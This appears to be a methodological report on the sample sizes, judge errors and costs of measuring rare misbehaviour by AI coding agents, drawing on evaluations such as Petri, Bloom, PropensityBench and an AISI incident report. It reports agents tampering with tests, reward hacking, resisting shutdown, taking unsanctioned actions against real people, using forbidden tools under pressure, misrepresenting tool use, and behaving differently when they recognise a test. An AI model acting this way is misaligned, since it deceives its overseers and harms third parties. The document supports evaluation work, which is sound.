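Some behaviours are common enough for a small sample to be informative. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents took unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. The 95% confidence interval, calculated with Wilson's method for small samples, is 4.5% to 14.4%.

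That interval covers only how much the share might have varied by chance if AISI had repeated the same evaluation with the same mix of models. The share also depends heavily on that mix. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs and nine of the ten cases, a rate of 21% with an interval of about 11% to 35%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had one case in 35 runs, and the other five models together had none in 44 runs. The 8.2% figure therefore doesn't describe any particular model, and it would have been higher if AISI had run Mythos 5 more often.

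The interval is also calculated as if the runs were independent, but later agents found and reused things that an earlier agent had left behind, so the real uncertainty is larger. The interval applies only to the setting tested, in which AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also made the task look impossible by legitimate means. AISI says that it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

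### New scenarios are worth more than repeats

Runs can depend on each other even if agents leave nothing behind. As with benchmark tasks, repeating one scenario is less informative than running new ones. Statisticians measure this dependence with the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of all the variation that lies between scenarios and not between runs of the same scenario. If each scenario gets k runs, a total of n runs carries about as much information as

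n_eff = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent runs. For 3,000 runs over 30 scenarios, k is 100. If ρ is 0.1, n_eff is 3,000/10.9, or about 275. The upper bound after a clean record is then roughly 3/275, or 1.1%, instead of 0.1%.

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 275 |
| 30 | 200 | 6,000 | 287 |
| 60 | 100 | 6,000 | 550 |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 1,579 |
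| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

With 30 scenarios, the institute can never get beyond the equivalent of 30/0.1 = 300 independent runs, however often it repeats them.

For rare behaviours, even a correlation of 0.1 implies very uneven rates across scenarios. For example, an agent might tamper in 10% of runs in one in every hundred scenarios and never in the rest. Its average rate would be 1 in 1,000, and ρ would be about 0.1. An evaluator who drew 30 scenarios at random would have a 74% chance of missing every scenario where the agent tampers, and would then see 3,000 clean runs. It would take about 300 scenarios to have a 95% chance of including at least one where it does.

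Real failures are often this concentrated. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on school mathematics problems made from templates in which only the numbers change. On one template, about 82% of a small OpenAI model's failures came from prompts with one particular value. Wording can matter even more. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model under test. Rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the probability went from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording.

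New scenarios cost more than repeats, because someone has to write and check them. If a scenario costs B to build and a run costs c, the cheapest number of runs for each scenario is

k = √[(B/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

If a scenario costs $200 to build, a run costs $2 and ρ = 0.1, the best number of runs per scenario is 30. If ten models share the scenarios, the building cost per model drops to $20, and the best number drops to about nine runs per scenario for each model.

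### When the judge is wrong

A model judge's mistakes matter more as the behaviour becomes rarer. Suppose a judge flags 90% of real cases (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of clean runs (its false-positive rate). If the agent tampers in 1 run in 1,000, then 100,000 runs contain 100 real cases, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean runs. Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged runs, or about 8%, are real cases. The judge flags 1.09% of all runs, nearly eleven times the true rate of 0.1%.

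Evaluators can correct for this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the form given in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), it is

true rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, this gives (0.01089 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01) = 0.001, which is the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes this correction for model judges, with both error rates estimated from a sample of outputs that people have labelled (a calibration set).

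The correction works badly for rare behaviours because it subtracts one number from another that is almost equal. If people had labelled 1,000 clean transcripts and the judge had flagged ten of them, the false-positive rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%. The corrected rate of tampering could then be anything from zero to about 6 in 1,000. People would have to label about 158,000 clean transcripts to reduce the standard error of the false-positive rate to a quarter of the tampering rate.

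Published calibration sets are far smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar, and checked it on 164 labelled pairs. The judge wrongly flagged 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs as similar (3.2%). Whenever it flagged less than 3.2% of a larger set, the formula gave a negative number and the study reported zero. The study's confidence intervals did account for uncertainty in the judge's error rates and for clustering by paper, by recalculating each result 10,000 times with resampled papers and error rates.

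The formula also becomes less stable as the judge gets worse. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the variance of the corrected estimate grows as 1/J², where J is the judge's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate. The paper finds that PPI++, another way of combining human labels with a judge's scores, works better with weak judges.

For a rare behaviour, the simplest remedy is to have people read every flagged transcript. In 3,000 runs, the judge in the example would flag about 33, which a person could probably read in a few days. This removes the false positives but doesn't find the cases the judge missed.

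If the judge misses some cases, the rule of three gives a higher upper bound of 3/(s × n), where s is the judge's sensitivity and n is the number of runs. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge monitoring agents in a live transaction service recognised only about a fifth of the known problem patterns. With a sensitivity of 20%, 3,000 runs without a flag would only rule out rates above 5 in 1,000. Correcting the flagged share can't help when no runs are flagged.

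Measuring a judge's sensitivity is hard because it requires real cases of tampering. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the institute would need about 70,000 runs to collect 70 of them. It would probably have to write examples or provoke an agent into tampering instead, and a judge might detect those cases more easily than real ones.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Several methods try to get more information from each run. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the worst queries in a small test to predict the worst ones in a much larger deployment. A query that gets a harmless answer today may still get a harmful one once in a thousand attempts. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, call this chance the query's elicitation probability. Their method works as follows:

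1. Draw a sample of queries, say 1,000, from the same source as the queries that the model will receive in use.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability p. This can mean sampling many answers, or calculating the probability that the model gives one particular harmful answer.
3. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p).
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, predicts a roughly straight line for many kinds of data.
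5. Extend the line to the share of interest, such as 1 in 100,000, and convert the score back into a probability.

Suppose that the worst 1% of queries have an elicitation probability p of at least 0.001, and the worst 0.1% have at least 0.01. Between these points, −log p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the line holds, it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, to 3.07 and then 2.05. This gives a forecast elicitation probability of about 4.6% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 13% for the worst of 100,000.

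Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, generating 100,000 queries for each. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. These forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they forecast misuse for 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86% of forecasts were that close. But the forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

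The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. That assumption fails if users change their behaviour or attackers adapt to the model. The line also depends on only ten queries. Jones and colleagues did not test forecasts for deployments more than a thousand times larger than the sample.

It wouldn't save the institute much money either. Estimating 1,000 elicitation probabilities with 100 rollouts each would cost $200,000 for one model. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this cost by calculating the probability of a single fixed sentence, which takes one pass through the model. No equivalent shortcut exists for an agent that can tamper with a test in many ways over dozens of steps.

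### Importance sampling

Importance sampling deliberately makes the behaviour more common in the test runs, then corrects the estimate to account for this. Suppose an agent tampers only when a test is impossible to pass, which is true of 1 task in 1,000, and that it tampers in 40% of those cases. Its overall rate is 4 in 10,000, so 1,000 ordinary runs would probably include no tampering. If the evaluator makes half the tasks impossible, 1,000 runs will produce about 200 cases. Impossible tasks are now 500 times as common as usual, so each case is given a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is 200 × 0.002/1,000, which is again 4 in 10,000.

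The correction only works if the evaluator knows how likely each input was under both the original and altered distributions. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, met this condition by using artificial inputs with each token drawn independently. They tested transformers with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards, and estimated how often a given token would be the model's top choice. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Each method could use about 65,000 model calls, while establishing the true values took 4.3 billion.

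Wu and Hilton's two importance sampling methods searched for inputs that raised the target token's score. These did better than fitting a curve to the model's internal values and extrapolating, and both approaches did better than ordinary sampling. They point out that a single token is an unrealistic target, since a developer could filter it out. The behaviours people worry about involve long outputs or actions in the world.

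In 2026, Angell and colleagues studied more realistic behaviour by estimating how often a model would answer a given query harmfully. They made harmful answers common by adding a vector to the model's internal activations that weakened its tendency to refuse. They then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

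A single run per request can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. In their ordinary sampling, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once. When it answered each one 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The ranking of two models changed after about 1,000 answers per request.

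Larger gains in efficiency are possible for much rarer events. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train a copy of the model to produce the event more often and sample from that copy. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, this was on average over 800 times more efficient than ordinary sampling, including the compute used for training. They measured this on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, using events that are easy to verify, such as whether certain tokens appear in the output. After training, 128 samples were enough on the smaller model to get within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in 95% of attempts.

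Long rollouts are a problem for any method that changes the model in this way. An answer's weight is the product of one ratio per token, so if each ratio is 1% too high, the weight after 1,000 tokens is too high by a factor of about 21,000. A coding agent's rollout can be much longer. These methods also need access to the model's parameters, which the institute can get for open models but usually not for commercial ones.

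Importance sampling can also fail without warning by returning an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that it often finds no triggering input for the rarest targets. They instead use multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of likelier steps. An evaluator might keep the tenth of samples that come closest to the behaviour, generate variations of them, and repeat. Six such steps reach a probability of one in a million. In tests on the same kind of small transformers, multilevel splitting was often better than the best earlier method that works on a model's internal values. The earlier method did better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily than overestimates.

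*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to models that the researchers can only query from outside, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. But the paper measures excessively long answers, and it's easy to tell how close an answer's length is to a threshold. Tampering usually either happens or doesn't, so the institute would have to invent a scale, perhaps based on whether the agent opened the test file, considered changing it or changed it.

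For commercial models, the most practical option is probably to choose inputs more carefully. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* describes a method that learns which inputs tend to cause failures and samples them more often. In one test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single mathematics template, this cut the number of runs by a factor of 156. Coding scenarios also have features that can be adjusted, such as the difficulty of the task or the wording of the instructions, but they are messier, so the reduction is unlikely to be as large.

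### A rate on adversarial prompts is not a rate in use

Red teaming means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave. It can show that a failure is possible and how it happens, but Yang and colleagues note that finding such an input doesn't establish how often the failure occurs. Eshra and colleagues similarly point out that the probability of a behaviour depends on both the model and the distribution of prompts. They warn against reading their own results as deployment rates, because their prompts are strings of tokens generated by a mathematical procedure.

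To convert test results into a rate in use, the institute needs to know how common each kind of situation is:

rate in use = sum over situations of (share of use × rate in that situation)

Suppose an agent tampers in 20% of runs when a test is impossible to pass and never otherwise. If 1 real task in 200 has an impossible test, the agent will tamper in 1 real task in 1,000. If 1 in 20 does, the agent will tamper in 1 in 100. More laboratory runs can't settle which rate is right, because both are compatible with the 20%. The institute would need data from firms on how often their agents face impossible tests. Without that data, the 20% is still useful for comparing models under pressure, but the institute can infer very little from it about how much tampering customers will see.

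### The institute's sampling costs

Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 for ten models takes 30,000 independent runs in total and costs $60,000, or 6% of the budget. Ruling out 1 in 10,000 costs $600,000, or 60% of the budget, and ruling out 1 in 100,000 would cost $6 million, six times the budget.

These are minimum costs, because they assume clean records and independent runs. With ρ = 0.1 and ten runs of each scenario, the institute would need 570 scenarios and 5,700 runs per model to get the equivalent of 3,000 independent runs. The runs would cost $114,000 for ten models, plus the cost of building the scenarios.

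The institute can avoid some of this by working in stages. It could start with one run of each of 300 scenarios, which costs $600 per model. If a model tampers in 5% of them, the institute doesn't need thousands more runs to know that the model has a problem. If this happened with five of the ten models, ending their tests there would save $27,000 of the original $60,000.

The capability study can also supply some of the runs. Eight passes over 500 tasks give 4,000 rollouts per model, and if the test files are unlocked, the institute only has to pay for judging the rollouts. With ρ = 0.1, they are equivalent to about 2,350 independent runs, enough to rule out an overall rate above about 1.3 in 1,000 if none shows tampering. But an agent that solves three-quarters of the tasks has a reason to tamper in only about 1,000 of those rollouts. The upper bound on the rate among runs where the agent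 is stuck would therefore be about 3 in 1,000, before allowing for clustering.

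## What realistic tests of behaviour cost

The institute could search the capability study's rollouts for test tampering at almost no extra cost. But those rollouts come from a well-known coding benchmark, and an agent that recognises the benchmark may avoid tampering because it knows it is being evaluated. Paying for more runs can't remove this effect.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, measured how easily a model can spot a test. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to read transcripts of its own work and decide whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified as evaluations all the SWE-bench transcripts, at least 98.9% of those from each of five other groups of tests, and only 5.4% of real conversations. The model seems to have recognised most of the tests by obvious features of their format, such as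 exam-style questions.

A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily think about whether it is being tested while it works. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included thoughts about how its work would be overseen or graded in 29% of SWE-bench runs, 76% of runs in tests of reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task properly) and 0.12% of real conversations. Such reasoning doesn't always change what a model does, but OpenAI reports that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

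### Why more runs don't help

Suppose an agent recognises a test in a share d of runs. It tampers at a rate p when it doesn't recognise the test and at a rate q when it does. The institute then measures

measured rate = (1 − d) × p + d × q

Suppose an agent tampers in 5% of runs when it suspects nothing and in 1% when it suspects a test, and it suspects a test in 80% of runs. The measured rate is then 1.8%. The margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points either way with 300 runs, and about 0.15 points with 30,000. At $2 each, the extra runs cost $59,400, and the estimate is still about a third of the 5% rate.

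Clean records have the same problem. If the agent never tampers once it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of them, only 300 of 3,000 clean runs are informative, and the upper bound on p rises from 0.1% to 1%. The institute wouldn't know this, because it can't observe d directly and an agent may not mention its suspicions. The bias could also go the other way if an agent treats a test as a game and cheats more freely.

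### Building scenarios by hand

To build a tampering scenario by hand, an engineer finds a software project, chooses a bug, and writes a test that no honest fix can pass. The engineer also supplies the agent's tools and instructions, runs the scenario on a few models, and corrects whatever makes it look artificial. If the work takes two days at $100 an hour, one scenario costs $1,600. Thirty would cost $48,000, and 300 would cost $480,000, nearly half the institute's budget.

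Hand-built test suites are therefore usually small. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) lists several that took a lot of effort to build, including a test of covert sabotage with 17 environments and a test of stealth with five.

Checking realism with human readers is relatively cheap. Workers who judged whether simulated users were people or bots for *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) earned $20 an hour. The final results used 16 of the 20 workers and 87 conversations. For *TurnFlow* (2026), a benchmark for agents in long conversations, people who checked the judge's scores earned $64 for a session of about four hours, or $16 an hour. Three annotators also rated 40 of its conversations for naturalness, with an average score of 4.4 out of 5. If each rating took ten minutes at the same wage, the 120 ratings would cost $320. The institute would need programmers, who cost more,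 and a model may still identify a scenario as a test even if it convinces a programmer.

### Automated audits with Petri

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool that automates much of this work:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of the situation and of what to look for.
2. An auditor model sets up the situation. It writes the target's system prompt (its standing instructions), plays the user, and invents tools and their results.
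3. The target, which is the model under test, responds over many turns. The auditor can go back to an earlier point and try something else.
4. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user.

Anthropic ran 111 seeds on each of 14 targets at launch. Five models served as auditors, which gave 111 × 5 = 555 transcripts per target. The same five models then judged every transcript, giving 555 × 5 = 2,775 sets of scores per target. The extra judges reduce the influence of any one judge's bias, but they don't add new observations of the target. The extra auditors do add observations, although transcripts that share a seed are probably correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, the 555 transcripts are equivalent to about 396 independent ones.

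Anthropic says that researchers can test a hypothesis in minutes. Writing good seed instructions takes longer, because current models aren't very good at inventing audit strategies and do better when the instructions are specific. Early auditors asked leading questions, created obviously artificial situations, or gave up after one refusal, so Anthropic had to revise their instructions repeatedly.

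Anthropic also warns that Petri's scores are generally informative for comparing models but rarely useful in absolute terms, because many seeds aren't designed to bring out the behaviour being scored. Suppose ten of the 111 seeds give a model the chance to tamper with tests, and it does so in five, for an overall rate of 4.5%. If Anthropic then added 70 seeds about other subjects, the rate would fall to 2.8% even though the model hadn't changed. To estimate a tampering rate, the institute would have to write its own seeds and decide which situations they should represent.

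### What drives the price of an audit

Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, part of Petri's current documentation, gives two main ways to control the cost. One is to limit the number of turns, which is 30 by default. The other is compaction, which shortens the conversation history when it gets too long, at some cost in accuracy. The auditor usually uses the most tokens because it rereads the history at every turn. If each turn adds t tokens, then over T turns the auditor reads about

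t × T × (T + 1) / 2

tokens. With 1,000 tokens per turn, that is 465,000 tokens over 30 turns and 120,000 over 15, so halving the length of an audit cuts the auditor's reading by about three-quarters. At an assumed $3 per million tokens, the longer audit costs about $1.40 for the auditor's reading. The target rereads much of the same text, which could double the cost. Caching would then bring it down again, so $2 for a graded rollout is a reasonable assumption.

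The judge normally reads everything only once, including any attempts that the auditor abandoned. Reading 30,000 tokens would cost $0.09 at the same price, or $0.45 with a model five times as expensive. Meridian Labs recommends using the strongest available model as the judge, with plenty of reasoning effort, because a weak judge's errors can hide real differences between targets. Running each seed five times multiplies the whole cost by about five, and checking the auditor's actions for realism adds model calls.

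Some audits fail. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* advises users to check first whether the auditor set up a coherent scenario, whether the conversation got stuck in a loop, and whether the target recognised the test. If a quarter of $2 audits are unusable, each usable one costs $2.67. Even after users discard transcripts in which the target voices suspicion, the rest may include some in which it suspected a test but didn't say so. A badly written scoring rubric is cheaper to fix than a failed audit, because users can rescore saved transcripts without running the auditor or target again.

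### Measuring one behaviour with Bloom

Petri explores many behaviours at once, while Bloom, a related tool from Anthropic, measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. A researcher describes the behaviour, and models then work out what to look for, write the scenarios, run them and judge the results.

Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to test 16 models for four behaviours: encouraging a user's delusions, carrying out sabotage when instructed, resisting shutdown, and favouring themselves when acting as judges. Designing, refining and generating these tests took only a few days. But each model went through three sets of 100 rollouts for each behaviour, which makes 4 × 16 × 3 × 100 = 19,200 rollouts. At $2 each they would cost $38,400, though some lasted only one turn and would cost much less.

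The judge agreed fairly well with people. Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand, and the scores from Claude Opus 4.1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs. The correlation was 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic reports 0.47 for GPT-5. With only 40 transcripts, the 95% interval for the best judge is roughly 0.75 to 0.92. The transcripts covered 12 behaviours, with only three or four examples of each. A judge with a high correlation puts transcripts in about the right order but could still draw the line between tampering and acceptable editing in the wrong place, although this judge agreed with people most often about the clearest cases.

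Gupta and colleagues also tested whether Bloom could distinguish ordinary models from copies they had instructed to behave oddly. It succeeded for nine of ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often as the altered one. One of the nine was writing code that works only for the known test cases, which is closely related to tampering. According to Anthropic, the altered model wrote such code in about 86% of rollouts and the ordinary one in about 39%.

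The 39% is hard to interpret because it depends on how Bloom is set up. In another of these comparisons, the measured gap between the ordinary and altered models was about six points on a ten-point scale when most models ran the scenarios, but only one point when GPT-5 ran them. Bloom also simulates tools instead of running them, and Gupta and colleagues say it is less suitable for checking whether code actually works. This is a serious limitation for the institute, because an agent in a simulated project edits imaginary files and another model makes up the test results.

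### Giving the auditor real codebases

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, studied almost exactly the institute's problem. They used Petri to run five scenarios in which an agent has to fix a bug but faces a test it cannot pass, and the user tells it not to modify the tests. They ran each scenario ten times under each condition, making 50 audits per condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the auditor and the target.

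They measured an audit's realism by its win rate, which is how often a judge shown its transcript next to a real one mistakes the real one for the audit. They compared each audit with 25 real transcripts. A perfect imitation would have a win rate of about 50%.

With standard Petri, the average win rate was 4.6%. It rose to 32.8% when the auditor could use real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, including one with a real bug from the plotting library Matplotlib. Codebases less relevant to the scenarios made the audits only slightly less realistic, which is encouraging for outsiders because many codebases are public. Measuring realism is also cheap. Fifty audits need 50 × 25 = 1,250 comparisons of two transcripts each. If each transcript is 30,000 tokens, the judge reads 75 million tokens, which would cost $225 at $3 per million.

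The greater realism didn't significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 hacked the task, but the samples were too small to show that realism has no effect. If the agent had hacked the task in 20% of the standard audits, the rate would have had to rise to about 45% in the realistic ones for an 80% chance of detecting the change. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 did hack slightly more often in the realistic audits, but the uncertainty was large. Kissane and colleagues also suggest that models may only change their behaviour when they are almost certain that they are, or aren't, in a test. A win rate of 32.8% may be too low to make them that certain.

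The institute could settle part of this for $1,200 by running 300 rollouts with plain scenarios and 300 with realistic versions. That would give it about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 18%.

The real transcripts are the weakest part of the measurement. All 25 came from the first author's own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Other people work on different projects and write differently, so the win rate of the same audits might be higher or lower against their transcripts. If the win rate varied between real transcripts with a standard deviation of 30 points, using only 25 would add a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The rise from 4.6% to 32.8% is more trustworthy than either number, because both conditions used the same real transcripts. The results also depend on the judge, because some models are much better than others at spotting audits.

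### When the situation itself looks like a test

Real codebases raised the win rate much less in a scenario where the target learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent it. The win rate was near 0% even with real resources. Rewriting the seed to be more detailed and plausible raised it to 15.0% without those resources, and adding them raised it only to 19.3%. For this scenario, Kissane and colleagues used a different set of 30 real transcripts, with ten coding sessions, ten harmful chats and ten chats with vulnerable users or users in unusual situations.

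Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two kinds of clues that can reveal to a model that it is being tested. Some come from the environment, such as inconsistent tool results or an implausible user, and an evaluator can fix these. Others come from the task itself. For example, a model rarely gets a message about its own shutdown together with the means to stop it, but the test needs both to measure what it is supposed to.

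Kissane and colleagues found the same effect when they compared real transcripts with each other. The judge tended to pick the harmful chats as the tests. Even a perfect copy of an unusual event might therefore never reach a 50% win rate against ordinary work. This is less of a problem for the institute than for someone who studies shutdown, because coding agents often face failing software tests.

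Making a scenario subtler can also reduce the number of runs that test the intended behaviour. In Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote seeds and added a classifier that makes the auditor revise unrealistic actions. Together these changes cut signs of evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. But some models also took less initiative, and the transcripts suggest that they missed opportunities that Anthropic had hidden among routine material. If only half the agents notice the opportunity to tamper, the institute needs twice as many runs to observe the same number of decisions.

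### Scenarios reviewed by experts

In 2025, before Petri had realism filters, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues tried to solve the problem with human review. For *PropensityBench*, they used models to generate 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (an AI system copying or spreading itself). They applied six kinds of pressure to each, such as deadlines or lost revenue, which produced 5,874 tasks. Then 54 qualified reviewers answered ten questions about the scenarios, such as whether the job could exist in that workplace and whether the task made sense. The team removed scenarios that reviewers found incoherent.

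This kind of review needn't be expensive. If one expert spends 20 minutes on each scenario at $50 an hour, reviewing all 979 costs about $16,000, or $17 per scenario. But the questions only test whether people find the scenarios plausible, not whether a model would take the transcripts for real work.

In each scenario, the agent has a safe tool and a forbidden one that would achieve the same result. The safe tool always returns an error, while messages put increasing pressure on the agent to finish. There are 13 pressure levels, including a starting level without pressure, and up to 12 turns at each, so one run can last 156 turns. One pass over all the tasks could take about 916,000 turns. A run ends early if the agent uses the forbidden tool, so the best-behaved models can cost the most to test.

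Scores on Scale AI's *PropensityBench* leaderboard range from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A score is the percentage of scenarios in which the agent uses the forbidden tool at any level of pressure, so it isn't a rate for everyday work. Without pressure, o3's figure was 2.2%. Small details such as tool names can also change the scores a lot. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tools harmless-sounding names, the score for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though the warnings stayed the same. A human reviewer could easily accept both sets of names as realistic, and thousands more runs with only one set wouldn't show how much the result depends on them.

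### Starting from real conversations

Developers can avoid much of this work by starting from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations from an earlier model, removed identifying information, and cut each one off after a user's message. They then had a newer model write the next reply and graded that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of these cases as tests, almost the same as the 5.4% for real conversations. Because the conversations are a random sample of those eligible, the results estimate how often the newer model would misbehave in real use, not just under pressure.

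For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model, which costs nothing. They were more accurate than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The worst miss was for "calculator hacking", where a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, so a test built from real conversations can still be unrealistic.

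Coding agents are harder to simulate because they depend on files and outside services that may have changed. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI employees and had another model simulate the results of the agent's tool calls. A judge mistook the simulated ending of a session for the real one 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when they gave the simulator the original session, the code as it had been at the time, past tool results and read-only access to network services. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 32.8% that Kissane and colleagues achieved, because both endings followed the same real beginning and the simulator had less to invent.

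An outside institute can't buy these records at any obvious price. Williams and colleagues tested a public alternative, the WildChat collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Estimates based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is surprisingly good for old data, but WildChat contains chats, not records of agents working on code. The institute would do better to ask a software firm for a few hundred coding sessions. It could use them as examples for its scenarios and as the real transcripts in a win-rate comparison, and the same agreement might provide usage records for its field study.

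### The institute's scenarios

The institute sets aside $150,000 for realistic scenarios and checking. This is an assumption, but the amount could pay for 300 scenarios:

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Building scenarios | 300 × 3.5 hours × $100 | $105,000 |
| Review by programmers | 300 × 2 reviewers × 0.5 hours × $100 | $30,000 |
| Trial runs, realism comparisons and checks on the judge | Allowance | $15,000 |
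| Total | | $150,000 |

Three and a half hours is much less than the two days assumed for a scenario built entirely by hand, but engineers may manage it if they start from public codebases and have models write the first drafts.

All ten models share the scenarios, so scenarios and checking cost $15,000 per model. The $60,000 already planned for sampling pays for ten runs of each scenario with each model, or 3,000 runs per model. With ρ = 0.1, these are equivalent to 1,579 independent runs. If a model never showed the behaviour in them, that would rule out rates above about 1.9 in 1,000 in situations like these. The propensity study then costs $210,000, of which scenarios and checking account for 71%. If the institute tested only one model, the study would cost $156,000, and scenarios and checking would account for 96% of it.

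The institute should spend only part of the $150,000 at first. It could build 30 scenarios for about $15,000 and measure their win rate against real coding sessions. If the rate stays near zero even with real codebases, the situation itself probably reveals that it is a test, and the institute should change the premise before it pays for the other 270. It should also keep the finished scenarios private, because future models may learn to recognise any that end up in their training data.

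## Running experiments with people who use AI

The institute's scenarios show how an agent behaves, but not whether developers who use it ship more defects. To find that out, the institute has to study developers at work. The most reliable method is a randomised trial, in which researchers choose at random which developers use AI, or which tasks they use it for. METR has run two such trials with developers, and the published details show what the money is spent on.

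### The steps of a trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe the first trial. The participants were experienced contributors to open-source software, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. The trial had six steps:

1. Choose a question and an outcome. METR measured how long real tasks took with and without AI. Developers listed the tasks and forecast their length before METR assigned each one at random, so AI couldn't influence what counted as a task.
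2. Recruit people. Of the 51 developers who filled in a survey, 16 ended up in the results.
3. Pay them. METR paid $150 an hour.
4. Train and supervise them. Each developer had a half-hour training call and an exit interview, and most had one to four calls in between. METR also checked their notes and screen recordings.
5. Follow up. Other programmers usually review a change before a project accepts it, and METR counted the time developers then spent on corrections. About 12% of tasks had not gone through review when the trial ended, so METR filled in an average.
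6. Analyse the data. This included labelling 143 hours of screen recordings by hand, to within about ten seconds.

Those 143 hours were 29% of the time developers spent on the tasks, so they spent about 493 hours in total. At $150 an hour, that comes to roughly $74,000. Each developer spent up to five more hours on calls, surveys and drawing up task lists, which adds at most $12,000. These estimates are calculated from the reported hours and leave out staff costs and the pay of three developers whose work METR excluded.

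### Slower with AI

The 16 developers completed 246 tasks, which took 19% longer on average when they could use AI. The 95% interval runs from 2% to 39% longer. METR estimated the effect with the equation

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the variation left over. The effect of AI is e^β − 1, so a β of about 0.17 means 19% more time.

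The forecasts were a cheap way to improve the estimate. Without them, the difference in average times was 34%, partly because the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder.

Forecasts got the direction of AI's effect wrong, though. The developers expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. METR also asked 88 experts in economics and machine learning, who on average predicted savings of 38 to 39%. The experts' rewards came to at most about $5,900, so their forecasts were far cheaper than the trial.

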